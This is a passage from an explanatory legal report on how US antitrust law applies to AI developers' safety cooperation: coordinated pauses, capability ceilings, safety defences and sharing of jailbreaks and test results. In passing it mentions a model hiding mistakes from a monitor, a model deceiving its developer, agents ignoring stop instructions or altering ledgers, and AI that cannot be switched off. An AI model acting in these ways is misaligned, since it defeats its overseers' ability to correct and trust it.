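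Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and objected to basing a limit on perplexity. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies can easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Perplexity measures a model before that stage.

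Cartels have a similar problem when members who agree not to compete on one thing compete on another. When the US government set airline fares, airlines competed on meals and frequent flights instead. Developers that agreed to a limit on perplexity would compete on reinforcement learning unless they limited that too. Each added limit would make the pacing agreement more effective, but a court would find less competition left among the developers.

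A capability limit restricts how good a product is rather than how many customers can buy it, but this makes little difference under antitrust law. After a poor harvest of durum wheat in 1961, American macaroni makers agreed to make their pasta from an equal blend of durum and other wheat, with no limit on how much they could sell. The FTC found that they had agreed to hold down the price of durum, and in 1965 a federal appeals court upheld its decision under the per se rule. AI developers who agreed to a capability limit would also be restricting the quality of their products, though not to buy an ingredient cheaply.

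### Pausing after a failed test

The most detailed plan for a pause dates from 2023. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers in AI governance, called it coordinated pausing. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
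4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet set safety thresholds.

A developer might find that its new model exceeds a threshold for helping to make a virus more dangerous, stop work on it, and notify three rivals, which then stop work on similar models. The developer's own pause is easy to defend, since a business may withdraw its own faulty product. The rivals' pauses cause most of the legal trouble, because their models have not been found to exceed the threshold.

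Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, but also little chance that it would work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, and none could be confident that the others would follow.

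In the contract version, developers agree with each other to pause when a model fails. Felstead considers this much riskier, because competitors are committing to reduce supply and a court could condemn the agreement as a naked output restriction.

In the auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but notes that one company's failed test still stops another company's work. Separate contracts would not help much if each developer signed only because it knew the others had accepted the same terms. Pausing only the model that failed would carry far less antitrust risk, but the honest developer would then fall behind while its rivals carried on, which is the problem the scheme is meant to solve.

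In the legal version, a statute requires developers to run the tests and pause. Felstead expects this to remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy, but sees no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon. The statute would have to require the pause, because companies would still need some form of immunity if it only allowed them to agree on one.

### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

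A company will not want to stop if its rivals can secretly continue, so it will want a firm commitment from each of them, prompt notice of a failed test, some way to check that everyone has stopped, and a penalty for anyone who has not. Felstead points out that these same features would prove that competitors had made an agreement, and on what terms. The commitment would show that they agreed, the notices would show when each learned that it had to stop, and the inspection reports would show that they carried the agreement out.

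In 1964 the economist George Stigler explained why cartels break down. Each member gains by cheating while the others comply, so a cartel lasts only if its members can detect cheating and respond to it. A pause among AI developers would have the same needs, and the temptation to cheat would probably be stronger, since a few months of secret work could put a company in the lead.

Anthropic has said publicly that it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It has also said a credible pause needs to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Felstead calls these sensible design choices, but a plaintiff would cite all of them as terms of an agreement. Amodei's embedded evaluators could verify compliance. An evaluator who reports on one company to the public or a regulator does not threaten competition, but if evaluators at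 four companies confirm to each company that the other three have stopped, they are helping to enforce the agreement.

Keeping the arrangement informal might leave less evidence, but an informal pause would be easier to break and would look worse if discovered. A written agreement with narrow terms at least lets a court see what the companies did not restrict.

### The case for the rule of reason

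Felstead's warning about the per se rule applies most strongly to a broad promise to slow development. The developers have several arguments, of varying strength, that a court should examine such an agreement's effects before condemning it.

One argument against automatically condemning a pause under the per se rule is that courts should first know that kind of agreement well, and no court has ruled on a pause triggered by an AI safety test. But the Supreme Court limited this argument in 1982, in a case from Arizona about doctors who had jointly set maximum fees. The doctors said that judges had little experience of antitrust in health care, but the Court applied the per se rule anyway because it knew price fixing well and did not need to relearn it for each industry. Plaintiffs would argue that courts also know output restrictions well and do not need to relearn them for AI.

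The developers could also argue that a pause only delays output, since customers keep the models they already have and later get safer ones. The carmakers allegedly agreed to delays too, some of only a year, and the government still sued. In a market where models go out of date within months, a delay can deprive customers of much of a new model's value.

The developers' best argument is that the pause is ancillary to joint testing. A developer that finds a dangerous capability has good reason to hide it if reporting it means stopping work while rivals catch up. If the rivals promise to stop similar work too, the developer loses less by reporting, and all of them learn about the danger sooner. On this account, the promise makes the testing programme work, much as a baker's promise not to compete with the buyer makes his shop worth buying.

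The argument that a pause is ancillary works only if the pause is narrow. The testing has to be real, and the pause should cover only models that plausibly share the failed model's fault and end when the companies have fixed it. The developers would also need evidence that companies would conceal failures without such a pause. A plaintiff could reply that the companies could instead promise to report every failure and let independent testers check, without anyone stopping work on a model that has not failed. A general ceiling on perplexity would be much harder to call ancillary, since the ceiling would be the main purpose of the agreement.

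Felstead also says a court might be more lenient toward pauses that are monitored and triggered by test results, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. That could persuade a judge to hear the evidence. A narrow pause tied to real joint testing has a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason, but an industry-wide limit on the pace of development probably does not. Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to show a benefit to competition, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers* the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself endangered the public.

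## Whether safety can justify less competition

Developers who agreed to slow AI development would want to tell a court that the agreement makes the world safer. Their defence would rest on four premises:

1. Competition pushes AI developers to spend less time and money on safety than they should.
2. Much of the resulting harm would fall on people who neither make nor buy AI.
3. No developer can solve this alone, because its rivals would simply overtake it.
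4. An agreement among developers is the least restrictive way to solve it.

A judge could accept all four premises and still reject the developers' conclusion that their agreement is reasonable and therefore lawful, because "reasonable" has a narrow meaning in antitrust law. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether the public would be better off with less competition.

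### Whether competition endangers the public

The leading case on a safety defence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers, who designed bridges, factories and airports for clients. From 1964 its code of ethics banned members from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before seeing any figure that would allow a comparison. The two then negotiated a fee, and if they could not agree, the client moved on to another engineer. If a client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

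The federal government sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts and defended the ban as a public safety measure. It argued that an economical design takes a lot of skilled work, so engineers who had to bid low would skimp on that work, and that clients who always hired the lowest bidder would end up with dangerous structures. The trial judge made detailed findings about the profession, but none on whether price competition had ever led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the judge should have examined that question, and held that it was unnecessary.

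The Court pointed out that the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees up. If fees fell anyway, engineers would be just as tempted to cut corners. The society's defence therefore confirmed that the ban was meant to restrain competition. An agreement to slow AI development faces the same problem, because it makes the world safer only if it keeps more capable models from customers who want them.

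The justices thought Congress had already decided, by passing the Sherman Act, that competition generally improves safety and quality as well as price, and that judges could not reopen that decision for one industry. They did not deny that competition can lead some suppliers to sell defective products, but they called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Any engineer could still refuse to quote before understanding the job, and any client could decide that quality mattered more than price, but the engineers could not agree to make that decision for every client.

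All eight justices who took part found the ban illegal, but only five joined this reasoning. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, thought it might prohibit too much. Blackmun wrote that a medical association's minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors but still be important to the profession. He voted against the engineers because their rule was far too broad. It stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even if the client had given all of them full details of the project.

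In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence for withholding information. Dental insurers wanted to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, so they asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims. The federation forbade its members to do so. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around one Indiana town and about two-thirds of the dentists around another. The federation argued that an insurer who judged a case from X-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment the patient needed.

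The Court unanimously ruled against the dentists. Like the engineers, they had argued that customers who got the information they wanted would make dangerous choices with it. The federation also had not shown that insurers' decisions had harmed any patient, and an insurer's clerks could not refuse a claim on the basis of an X-ray without a licensed dentist's review. One of the federation's founders had earlier described the dispute as an "economic war". AI developers would be in a similar position if they agreed to withhold raw safety test results from business customers on the grounds that customers might misread them.

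The premise that competition makes AI less safe is partly true. Felstead cites work by the philosopher Amanda Askell and colleagues, who describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which all the developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes it gains by defecting. A developer may also believe that it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that the responsible course is to stay ahead of them. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work on their own models in 2026 despite the competition. Customers also reward some kinds of safety. A company will not keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its files, so developers compete to prevent that. They have much less commercial reason to prevent harm to strangers. Under *Professional Engineers*, a court would not hear evidence for the premise as a defence.

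### Harm to outsiders and the need to act together

The engineers' case already involved danger to outsiders, since people who drive across a bridge have usually not hired its designer. The Supreme Court still refused to make an exception for dangerous products. It noted that cars, drugs, aircraft parts and heavy equipment can all seriously harm the public if badly made, and concluded that an exception for such goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

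Much of the danger from AI, like that from smog, falls on people who are not customers. Economists call such harm an externality and generally accept that markets handle externalities badly. But the usual remedy is a tax or a regulation, not an agreement among the companies that cause the harm.

The claim that developers must act together is also plausible. As Felstead recounts, Anthropic has written that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the chance to deliberate. But for a pause to be useful, Anthropic also wants verification and several well-funded developers in several countries stopping on the same terms. It warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. An agreement among a few American companies might therefore restrict competition without solving the problem.

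The law may forbid competitors to act together even when that is the only way they can achieve something good. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C. About 100 lawyers handled most of the appointed criminal work for defendants too poor to pay. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, and the mayor said the city had no money for more. In September 1983, about 90% of these lawyers stopped taking new cases. Within ten days, court officials believed the criminal justice system was close to collapse. The city raised the rate to $35 for all work, and the lawyers returned.

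An administrative judge at the FTC found that the lawyers had broken the law but recommended dropping the case. City officials themselves thought the outcome was beneficial, since higher fees would attract more lawyers and give defendants better representation. The FTC refused to drop the case, and the Supreme Court sided with it. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that defendants now had better lawyers, and that the city would not have raised fees soon without the boycott. It still held the boycott illegal under the per se rule, and said it was not its task to judge the "social utility or political wisdom of price-fixing agreements".

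AI developers could point out that the lawyers wanted more money, while companies that pause would give up sales. That difference is real but may not be enough to distinguish the cases. The Court said the lawyers' motives, however altruistic, did not matter because their immediate aim was to raise their own pay. A joint pause also benefits its members commercially, since it spares each the cost of keeping up with the others.

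### When buyers cannot judge quality

Safety arguments are more likely to succeed when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why this can ruin a market. Suppose half the used cars for sale are sound and worth $10,000, and half are faulty and worth $4,000, but buyers cannot tell which is which. A buyer will offer about $7,000. Owners of sound cars will not sell at that price, so only the faulty cars are left for sale. A rule that helps buyers recognise a sound car can therefore increase competition.

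The Supreme Court cited Akerlof in *California Dental Assn. v. FTC* (1999). About three-quarters of California's dentists belonged to the association, and its code of ethics barred false or misleading advertising. The FTC found that in practice the association also stopped truthful advertising. Members could not call their fees "low" or "reasonable", offer a discount on all services without listing the details of each, or make any claims about quality. An appeals court upheld the FTC's decision using an abbreviated "quick look" analysis.

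The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was too quick. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the majority wrote of "striking disparities" between what dentists and patients know. A patient with a broken filling, for example, may not know whether poor dental work or a hard walnut caused the break. The majority thought that stricter advertising rules might help patients by replacing vague promises with exact prices they could check. It found this theory plausible enough for a court to examine the evidence properly, but did not decide that the rules had this effect.

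Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the other four, thought the evidence was already clear. The association had made almost no effort to separate true claims from false ones. A witness had testified that a discount advertisement following the rules would probably fill two pages of the telephone book, so nobody would place one. Breyer accepted that a ban on truthful claims might in theory help stop false ones, but found no significant evidence that the association needed such a ban.

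In *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2000), the Ninth Circuit examined the record more fully and found that patients were poor judges of dental quality. The FTC cited research showing that broad advertising restrictions had raised prices in other professions, but the court concluded that the benefits of the association's rules outweighed the harm and that the FTC had not proved otherwise. The FTC dismissed the case in 2001.

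Most buyers of AI are at least as badly placed to judge quality as the patients in *California Dental*. A hospital can check whether a model writes clear letters, but it will struggle to find a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. If several developers agreed not to advertise a model as "safe" without publishing the test behind the claim, they could cite that case to defend the agreement.

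The decision would help them much less in defending a pause. The majority stressed that the relevant output was dental treatment, not advertising, and limits on advertising need not reduce the amount of treatment. A pause, however, directly reduces what AI customers can buy. The majority also left in place the rule that courts can quickly condemn an obvious restriction on price or output.

### Less restrictive alternatives

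The law does not require an agreement to be the least restrictive remedy, as *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) shows. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed rules that limited what colleges could give football and basketball players. The NCAA, the governing body that had lost the television case in 1984, did not dispute that its rules lowered players' compensation. It argued that fans value college sport because the players are amateurs, so the limits gave fans a choice they would not otherwise have.

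This was an argument about a better product, and the trial judge tested it. The NCAA's only economic expert on what fans wanted had not studied any standard measure of demand, but had interviewed people connected with the NCAA and its colleges, whom the NCAA's lawyers had chosen. The players showed that college sport had become more popular as the NCAA allowed more kinds of payment. However, the judge accepted that unlimited payments unrelated to education might blur the line between college and professional sport and put fans off.

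The players then had to show that "substantially less restrictive" rules would work as well. They showed this for education-related benefits, such as tutoring and graduate school scholarships, because nobody would mistake these for a professional salary. The judge struck down the limits on those benefits but left the limits on other pay in place. The NCAA appealed, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the judge's order. The players had not asked the Court to review the remaining limits, so it did not rule on them.

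The trial judge had also said that courts should leave the NCAA "ample latitude" and not make marginal adjustments to broadly reasonable rules. AI developers would therefore not have to prove that their agreement was the least restrictive one possible. But the court compares alternatives only after the defendants have shown a benefit to competition. Developers who could show only a benefit to public safety would lose before that stage.

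*Alston* also left open whether a benefit in one market can excuse harm in another. The NCAA's rules harmed players and supposedly helped fans. Some outside groups argued that courts should not weigh the benefit to fans against the harm to players, but the players had not objected to this, so the Court expressed no view. A benefit to people who take no part in any relevant market would be even harder to count than a benefit to paying fans.

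The NCAA also sought leniency on broader grounds. *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*, from the law firm Constantine Cannon, quotes the Court's refusal to excuse restraints on the ground that they serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition". The Federalist Society's *NCAA v. Alston and the Future of Antitrust* notes that the Court also refused to grant colleges immunity as non-commercial institutions and left that question to Congress.

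### Safer products and public safety

These cases distinguish two safety arguments that a company can make for its agreement. The first is that the agreement makes products safer for buyers or helps buyers find safer ones. The second is that public safety is worth more than competition. Courts can weigh the first far more easily, because competition is supposed to produce better products and better-informed buyers. The *Professional Engineers* decision rules out the second, at least as a defence to an agreement that suppresses competition.

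Suppose five developers agree on a common method for measuring how often their agents take actions that users did not authorise, and agree to publish the results. A bank choosing between agents could compare them, and a developer with a poor score would have a reason to improve it. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the dentists lost because they had agreed to withhold information that customers wanted, whereas these developers would be supplying it. Their agreement should easily pass review under the rule of reason if each remains free to run other tests and to release its model whatever the result. It would be riskier if they also agreed not to publish any other safety results, since a developer with a better test could not then advertise it.

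Suppose the five agree not to release any agent until it passes a set test. The legal argument depends on whom the test protects. If it checks that an agent will not leak a customer's passwords, the developers can argue that customers want this protection but cannot check for it themselves. They can add that one disastrous leak would make customers distrust every agent, even the secure ones. Blackmun's example of minimum standards for doctors also supports their case, although it comes from an opinion that only two justices supported.

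If the test instead checks that the model refuses to help make a biological weapon, most of the benefit goes to people who are not the developers' customers. Some customers, such as biologists whose legitimate questions the model keeps rejecting, may even prefer a model with fewer refusals. The developers could still argue that businesses will not buy from a company whose model has helped to kill people, and that each company wants to avoid being sued. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court noted that lower courts had upheld marketing restraints that sellers adopted for safety reasons, including protection from liability. It added that those restraints had no anticompetitive effect, so the developers would need to show that their rule left competition largely intact.

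A plaintiff would also suggest replacing the minimum safeguard with a label. The developers could publish which models had passed the test, and customers who cared could avoid the rest. A label would work quite well for protecting passwords, because a customer who ignores it bears most of the loss, but not for preventing biological weapons, because a person seeking one would choose a model that had failed. The developers therefore need a ban most when the safeguard benefits people other than the customer, but a ban is also hardest to defend under antitrust law in those cases.

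Suppose the five agree not to release any model above a set level of capability for a year. Customers who want a less capable and more predictable model can usually buy one already. The ceiling affects customers who want a more capable model, and it protects the public only by keeping that model from those customers. This closely resembles the engineers' ban, in which the members of one profession decided for every client how much competition was safe.

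Constantine Cannon reports that the Court in *Alston* rejected the idea that a defendant can justify a restraint by relabelling it as product design. The developers might make this argument by saying that they sell a distinct product, AI that advances at a responsible pace, much as the NCAA said it sold amateur sport. But one developer can offer responsibly paced AI by itself. The agreement's only added effect is to stop customers from buying the alternative from the other four.

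### Whether AI is different in kind

Felstead's suggestion that courts might be more lenient because AI's risks are catastrophic has some force. The Supreme Court assumed in *Professional Engineers* that competition "ultimately" produces better goods, and this usually takes some trial and error. If a bridge collapses, clients avoid the engineer, and others learn from the mistake. A catastrophe caused by AI might leave nobody able to learn from it. In 1978 regulators also oversaw many of the dangerous products on the Court's list, such as drugs and aircraft parts, so the public did not depend on competition alone for safety.

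One objection is that judges are badly placed to weigh lost competition against added safety. Suppose a six-month pause would cost customers $10 billion and cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points. The pause would save 1,000 lives on average. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the benefit would be $10 billion, equal to the cost. But if the pause cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would be $1 billion, a tenth of the cost. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and a trial between a few companies and their customers is a poor way to settle the disagreement.

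One antitrust expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a related objection, saying that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids offsetting competitive harm with other benefits, that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it, and that allowing it once would invite arguments for many other social and economic goals. European law gives such goals somewhat more room, as the EU's top court showed in its 2002 *Wouters* ruling on the Dutch bar. American judges who wanted to follow that approach would have to get around several Supreme Court decisions, which trial judges cannot overrule.

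The special nature of AI might still matter indirectly, because a judge who takes the danger seriously may be more willing to hear evidence about a narrow safeguard, or to believe that customers value it. That could decide a close case about a minimum test before release, but it would probably not save a general ceiling. Felstead also notes that a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation and treble damages before any court reaches the question, so a defence that might work is of limited use to them.

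Legislatures can decide that safety justifies less competition, even though courts refuse to. The Supreme Court told the engineers that arguments about the special character of an industry belong in Congress, which had already given farm cooperatives and insurers some exemption from antitrust law. Congress had also passed the Brooks Act, which requires the federal government to choose engineers in much the way the society wanted. The engineers cited the act as evidence that their ban was reasonable. The Court answered that one buyer's decision not to seek lower prices through competition did not allow sellers to impose that decision on every other buyer.

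## Sharing threat information, incidents and test results

AI developers cooperate mostly by sharing information, such as how an attacker got past a safeguard. This carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to pause, because each company can still decide for itself how to use the information. But rivals who know enough about each other's plans may compete less hard even without agreeing to.

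### How information supports a cartel

Suppose a developer could release a new model in March or hold it until September. It doesn't know when its main rival will release, so it chooses March in case the rival is early. If the rival's engineers mention that their own model won't be ready before October, the developer can wait until September with little risk that the rival will release first. It may spend the extra months on safety tests, but its customers still wait half a year for a better model.

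Sharing information also helps members of an existing cartel catch cheats. If four developers have secretly agreed not to cut prices, each is much less tempted to offer a large customer a quiet discount when all four see each other's invoices every week.

A court can therefore treat an exchange of information as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices or output. It can also find that the agreement to exchange information is itself an unreasonable restraint of trade, even if nobody agreed on a price.

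### Timber, boxes and plasterboard

The Supreme Court first condemned an exchange of this kind in *American Column and Lumber* (1921). About 365 hardwood producers, with roughly a third of the country's output, reported their production, stocks and every sale, including the price and the buyer, to their trade association. The association circulated the details to all of them, and its statistician urged them not to produce too much. The producers had not formally agreed on prices, but the Court thought real competitors would not give each other such minute details of their business. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the information helped small mills compete more intelligently.

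Four years later the Court allowed flooring manufacturers to exchange average costs and figures on past sales. Their association did not name customers, and it shared its statistics widely with non-members.

*Container Corporation* (1969) involved a much looser arrangement. Eighteen companies made about 90% of the cardboard boxes sold in the southeastern United States. When one asked a rival what it had last charged a particular customer, the rival usually answered, expecting the same in return. The Supreme Court found this unlawful. There were few large sellers, the boxes were nearly identical and customers chose suppliers on price, so a company that knew a rival's price tended to match it rather than undercut it.

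In *United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering customers. They said they did this to make sure they could lawfully match a rival's discount. The Court rejected this as a general excuse but held that exchanging price information is not automatically illegal and can make a market more competitive. It told judges to look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

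Courts now judge a pure exchange of information under the rule of reason. In a 2001 case about oil companies that had compared salaries, a federal appeals court said an exchange is more dangerous when the figures are current, private, and tied to a named company rather than averaged. Meetings at which rivals discuss the figures also add to the suspicion.

The small number of frontier AI developers counts against them. But their products differ and change quickly, which makes stable coordination harder for them than it was for the box makers. The kind of information they share will probably decide most cases.

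### Which safety information is risky

A report that a company's next model passed its final safety test yesterday can reveal the company's launch plans, whereas a report that a certain string of characters defeats a safeguard describes only a technical fault. No court has ruled on an exchange of AI safety information, so the ratings below are judgements based on the factors courts use.

| Information | What a rival could learn | Antitrust risk | How to reduce it |
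|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak methods | Which safeguards are weak | Low | Share the prompt and the fix, without sales or usage figures |
| Misuse reports | Who a company's customers are and what they use its models for | Low to moderate | Share traces of the attacker and leave out ordinary customers |
| Incident reports | Which products a company is trying out internally | Low to moderate | Let an independent body remove names and circulate the lesson |
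| Test results on released models | Little that a skilled customer could not discover | Low | Publish the results |
| Test results on unreleased models | How good the next model is and how soon it may be ready | High | Let an independent tester report to the developer and warn others only of the fault |
| Release dates | How long a company can wait before responding | Very high | Tell a government agency if necessary, but not rivals |
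| Compute plans | How large the next model will be and when training may finish | Very high | Let an independent body publish old industry totals |

An incident report can unintentionally reveal commercial information to rivals. If a developer warns them that its experimental accounting agent altered a customer's ledger, they learn that the developer is building an accounting product. They could protect themselves just as well if the developer reported only that an agent with permission to edit financial records had ignored an instruction to stop.

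Antitrust lawyers have traditionally made information exchanges safer by aggregating the data and delaying its release. Under guidance they withdrew in 2023, American antitrust agencies would not normally challenge hospitals for joining a survey of prices or wages if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five hospitals, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of the figure.

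Frontier developers would find those conditions hard to meet. If only two companies contribute to an average, each can work out the other's figure by subtraction. Even with six contributors, a company with half the users would account for much of any total based on usage.

Aggregating and delaying threat information makes much of it useless to defenders. They need the details of individual attacks to block them, and a three-month-old warning may come too late. Developers who share jailbreaks have to defend the exchange under antitrust law on the ground that the information is technical instead. Release dates and compute plans can be aggregated and delayed, since old totals would satisfy most researchers and rivals seldom have a safety reason to know more.

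Test results on unreleased models are the hardest case because the specific, current results that are most useful also reveal the most about a rival's plans. An independent tester can help. If it found that one company's unreleased model hides its mistakes from a monitor, it could tell that company everything and send the others a description of the fault without naming the company or the model. The description might still identify the company if only one was known to be close to a release, so the tester might also need to delay the warning slightly or send it with several other warnings. ProMarket describes plans for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, which would exchange security warnings across critical industries and could take this role.

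### What the developers have shared

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks under an agreement of March 2025, and sharing this kind of information carries little antitrust risk. But Felstead notes that few details of how the exchange works are public, so outsiders can't tell whether members also learn about each other's unreleased products.

The Forum has been more cautious about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Senator Schiff's office in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not look unusual. Companies could spot the pattern more easily by comparing network addresses or hashed prompts.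 Hashing converts each prompt into a code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed stopping it at all. The caution about detection seems excessive, because technical traces of fraudulent accounts reveal little about prices or plans, and the companies could leave out information about legitimate customers. The reluctance to discuss stopping distillation is more understandable. If members agreed to ban the same accounts, a customer wrongly accused of distillation would lose several suppliers at once and might sue them for a group boycott.

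Antitrust law is probably not the only reason companies share so little. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central factor but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may matter too. Its contributors have a stake in the remedy, since their institute drafted a legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the current bill. Still, a company's lawyers may reasonably block a useful conversation if they cannot predict what the engineers will say, and smaller companies are less able to afford a lawyer to check every exchange.

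The 2025 cross-evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic carried little antitrust risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) confirms that all the models were already public. Both companies published their findings, so customers could use them to choose between the two products.

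Testing only released models also limited the safety benefit, because the tests could only find faults in products that people were already using. Testing unreleased models would have let each developer fix faults before they hurt anyone, but it would also have shown each company how far ahead or behind it was, and perhaps how soon the other would launch. An independent tester could have provided most of the safety benefit without revealing this to either company.

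The two companies cooperated again, on a more sensitive subject. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They said the public faced no immediate threat and supported the government's call to move faster to newer encryption standards, which do not share the weaknesses.

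Sending the findings to the government carries less antitrust risk than sending them to a rival, because the government does not sell a competing model. The companies did not say whether they had shown each other their findings. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, mainly for security. Withholding these details also keeps rivals from learning how capable each unreleased model was at a given time.

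The companies go beyond sharing information in one part of the joint statement, where they say they are both strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Each company has an obvious reason to do this on its own. But if they had agreed on which requests to refuse, a cryptographer whose legitimate requests both companies' models refused could argue that the companies had jointly restricted a feature. The joint statement proves that the companies were in contact, but it is weak evidence of such an agreement.

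### The cybersecurity precedents

Companies had similar worries about sharing warnings of computer attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing threat information with competitors, but said antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as Just Security recounts. The agencies reasoned that threat information is usually very technical and unlike current prices or business plans.

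The 2014 statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and many companies remained hesitant. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows private companies to exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other against an attack, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The act does not protect price fixing or other ordinary cartel conduct.

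Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this law already covers some sharing between AI developers. The argument is strongest for attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because these are attacks on a computer system. It is less certain for jailbreaks. A jailbreak defeats a safeguard, but the law was written to protect computer systems and their data, and a user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison may harm neither. The argument is weakest for a test showing that a model deceives its own developer, since there may be no attacker.

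The law's protection is also temporary. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency had helped hold up a long-term renewal. A draft AI bill would extend the law through fiscal year 2035. Companies cannot safely rely on the law for a permanent exchange while Congress renews it for only months at a time.

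### The Schiff and Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would protect two or more companies that exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk. The list includes theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off. It also covers self-improving AI and unauthorised access that could lead to these dangers.

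The bill would clearly help developers compare fraudulent accounts or tell each other that an unreleased model can assist with a biological weapon. It would not cover an exchange about chatbots giving bad financial advice, because that is not a listed risk. Senator Schiff's office names the Frontier Model Forum as one of the bodies through which companies could share such information (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

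Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing the risk, so at most an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. A recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. The bill expressly does not protect exchanges of price or cost information, but it does not mention release dates or compute plans. A developer might argue that rivals need its release date to prepare for a new kind of attack, but it would then have to prove that the exchange had almost no commercial purpose.

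The bill's exemption is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove. This limits the reassurance it gives companies, because a plaintiff with a plausible complaint could often still reach expensive discovery before the companies established that the exemption applied.

A second exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce a listed risk, provided they first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. They would not need approval, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public. The department could ask a court to stop a plan that failed the bill's conditions and violated antitrust law, or one that was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

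Senator Schiff's office lists price fixing and boycotts among the conduct that would stay illegal. But the bill's clause preserving those prohibitions applies only to the exemption for sharing information. Companies that jointly denied a group of customers access to a dangerous model might therefore claim protection under the second exemption, though they would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose.

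The sponsors had offered an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record (2026). That version protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, while the 23 July bill also explicitly protects the agreement to delay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation. The separate Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* records no later step. Until Congress passes the bill, developers have no antitrust exemption written specifically for AI threat information.

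## Refusing membership or access: boycotts and fair procedure

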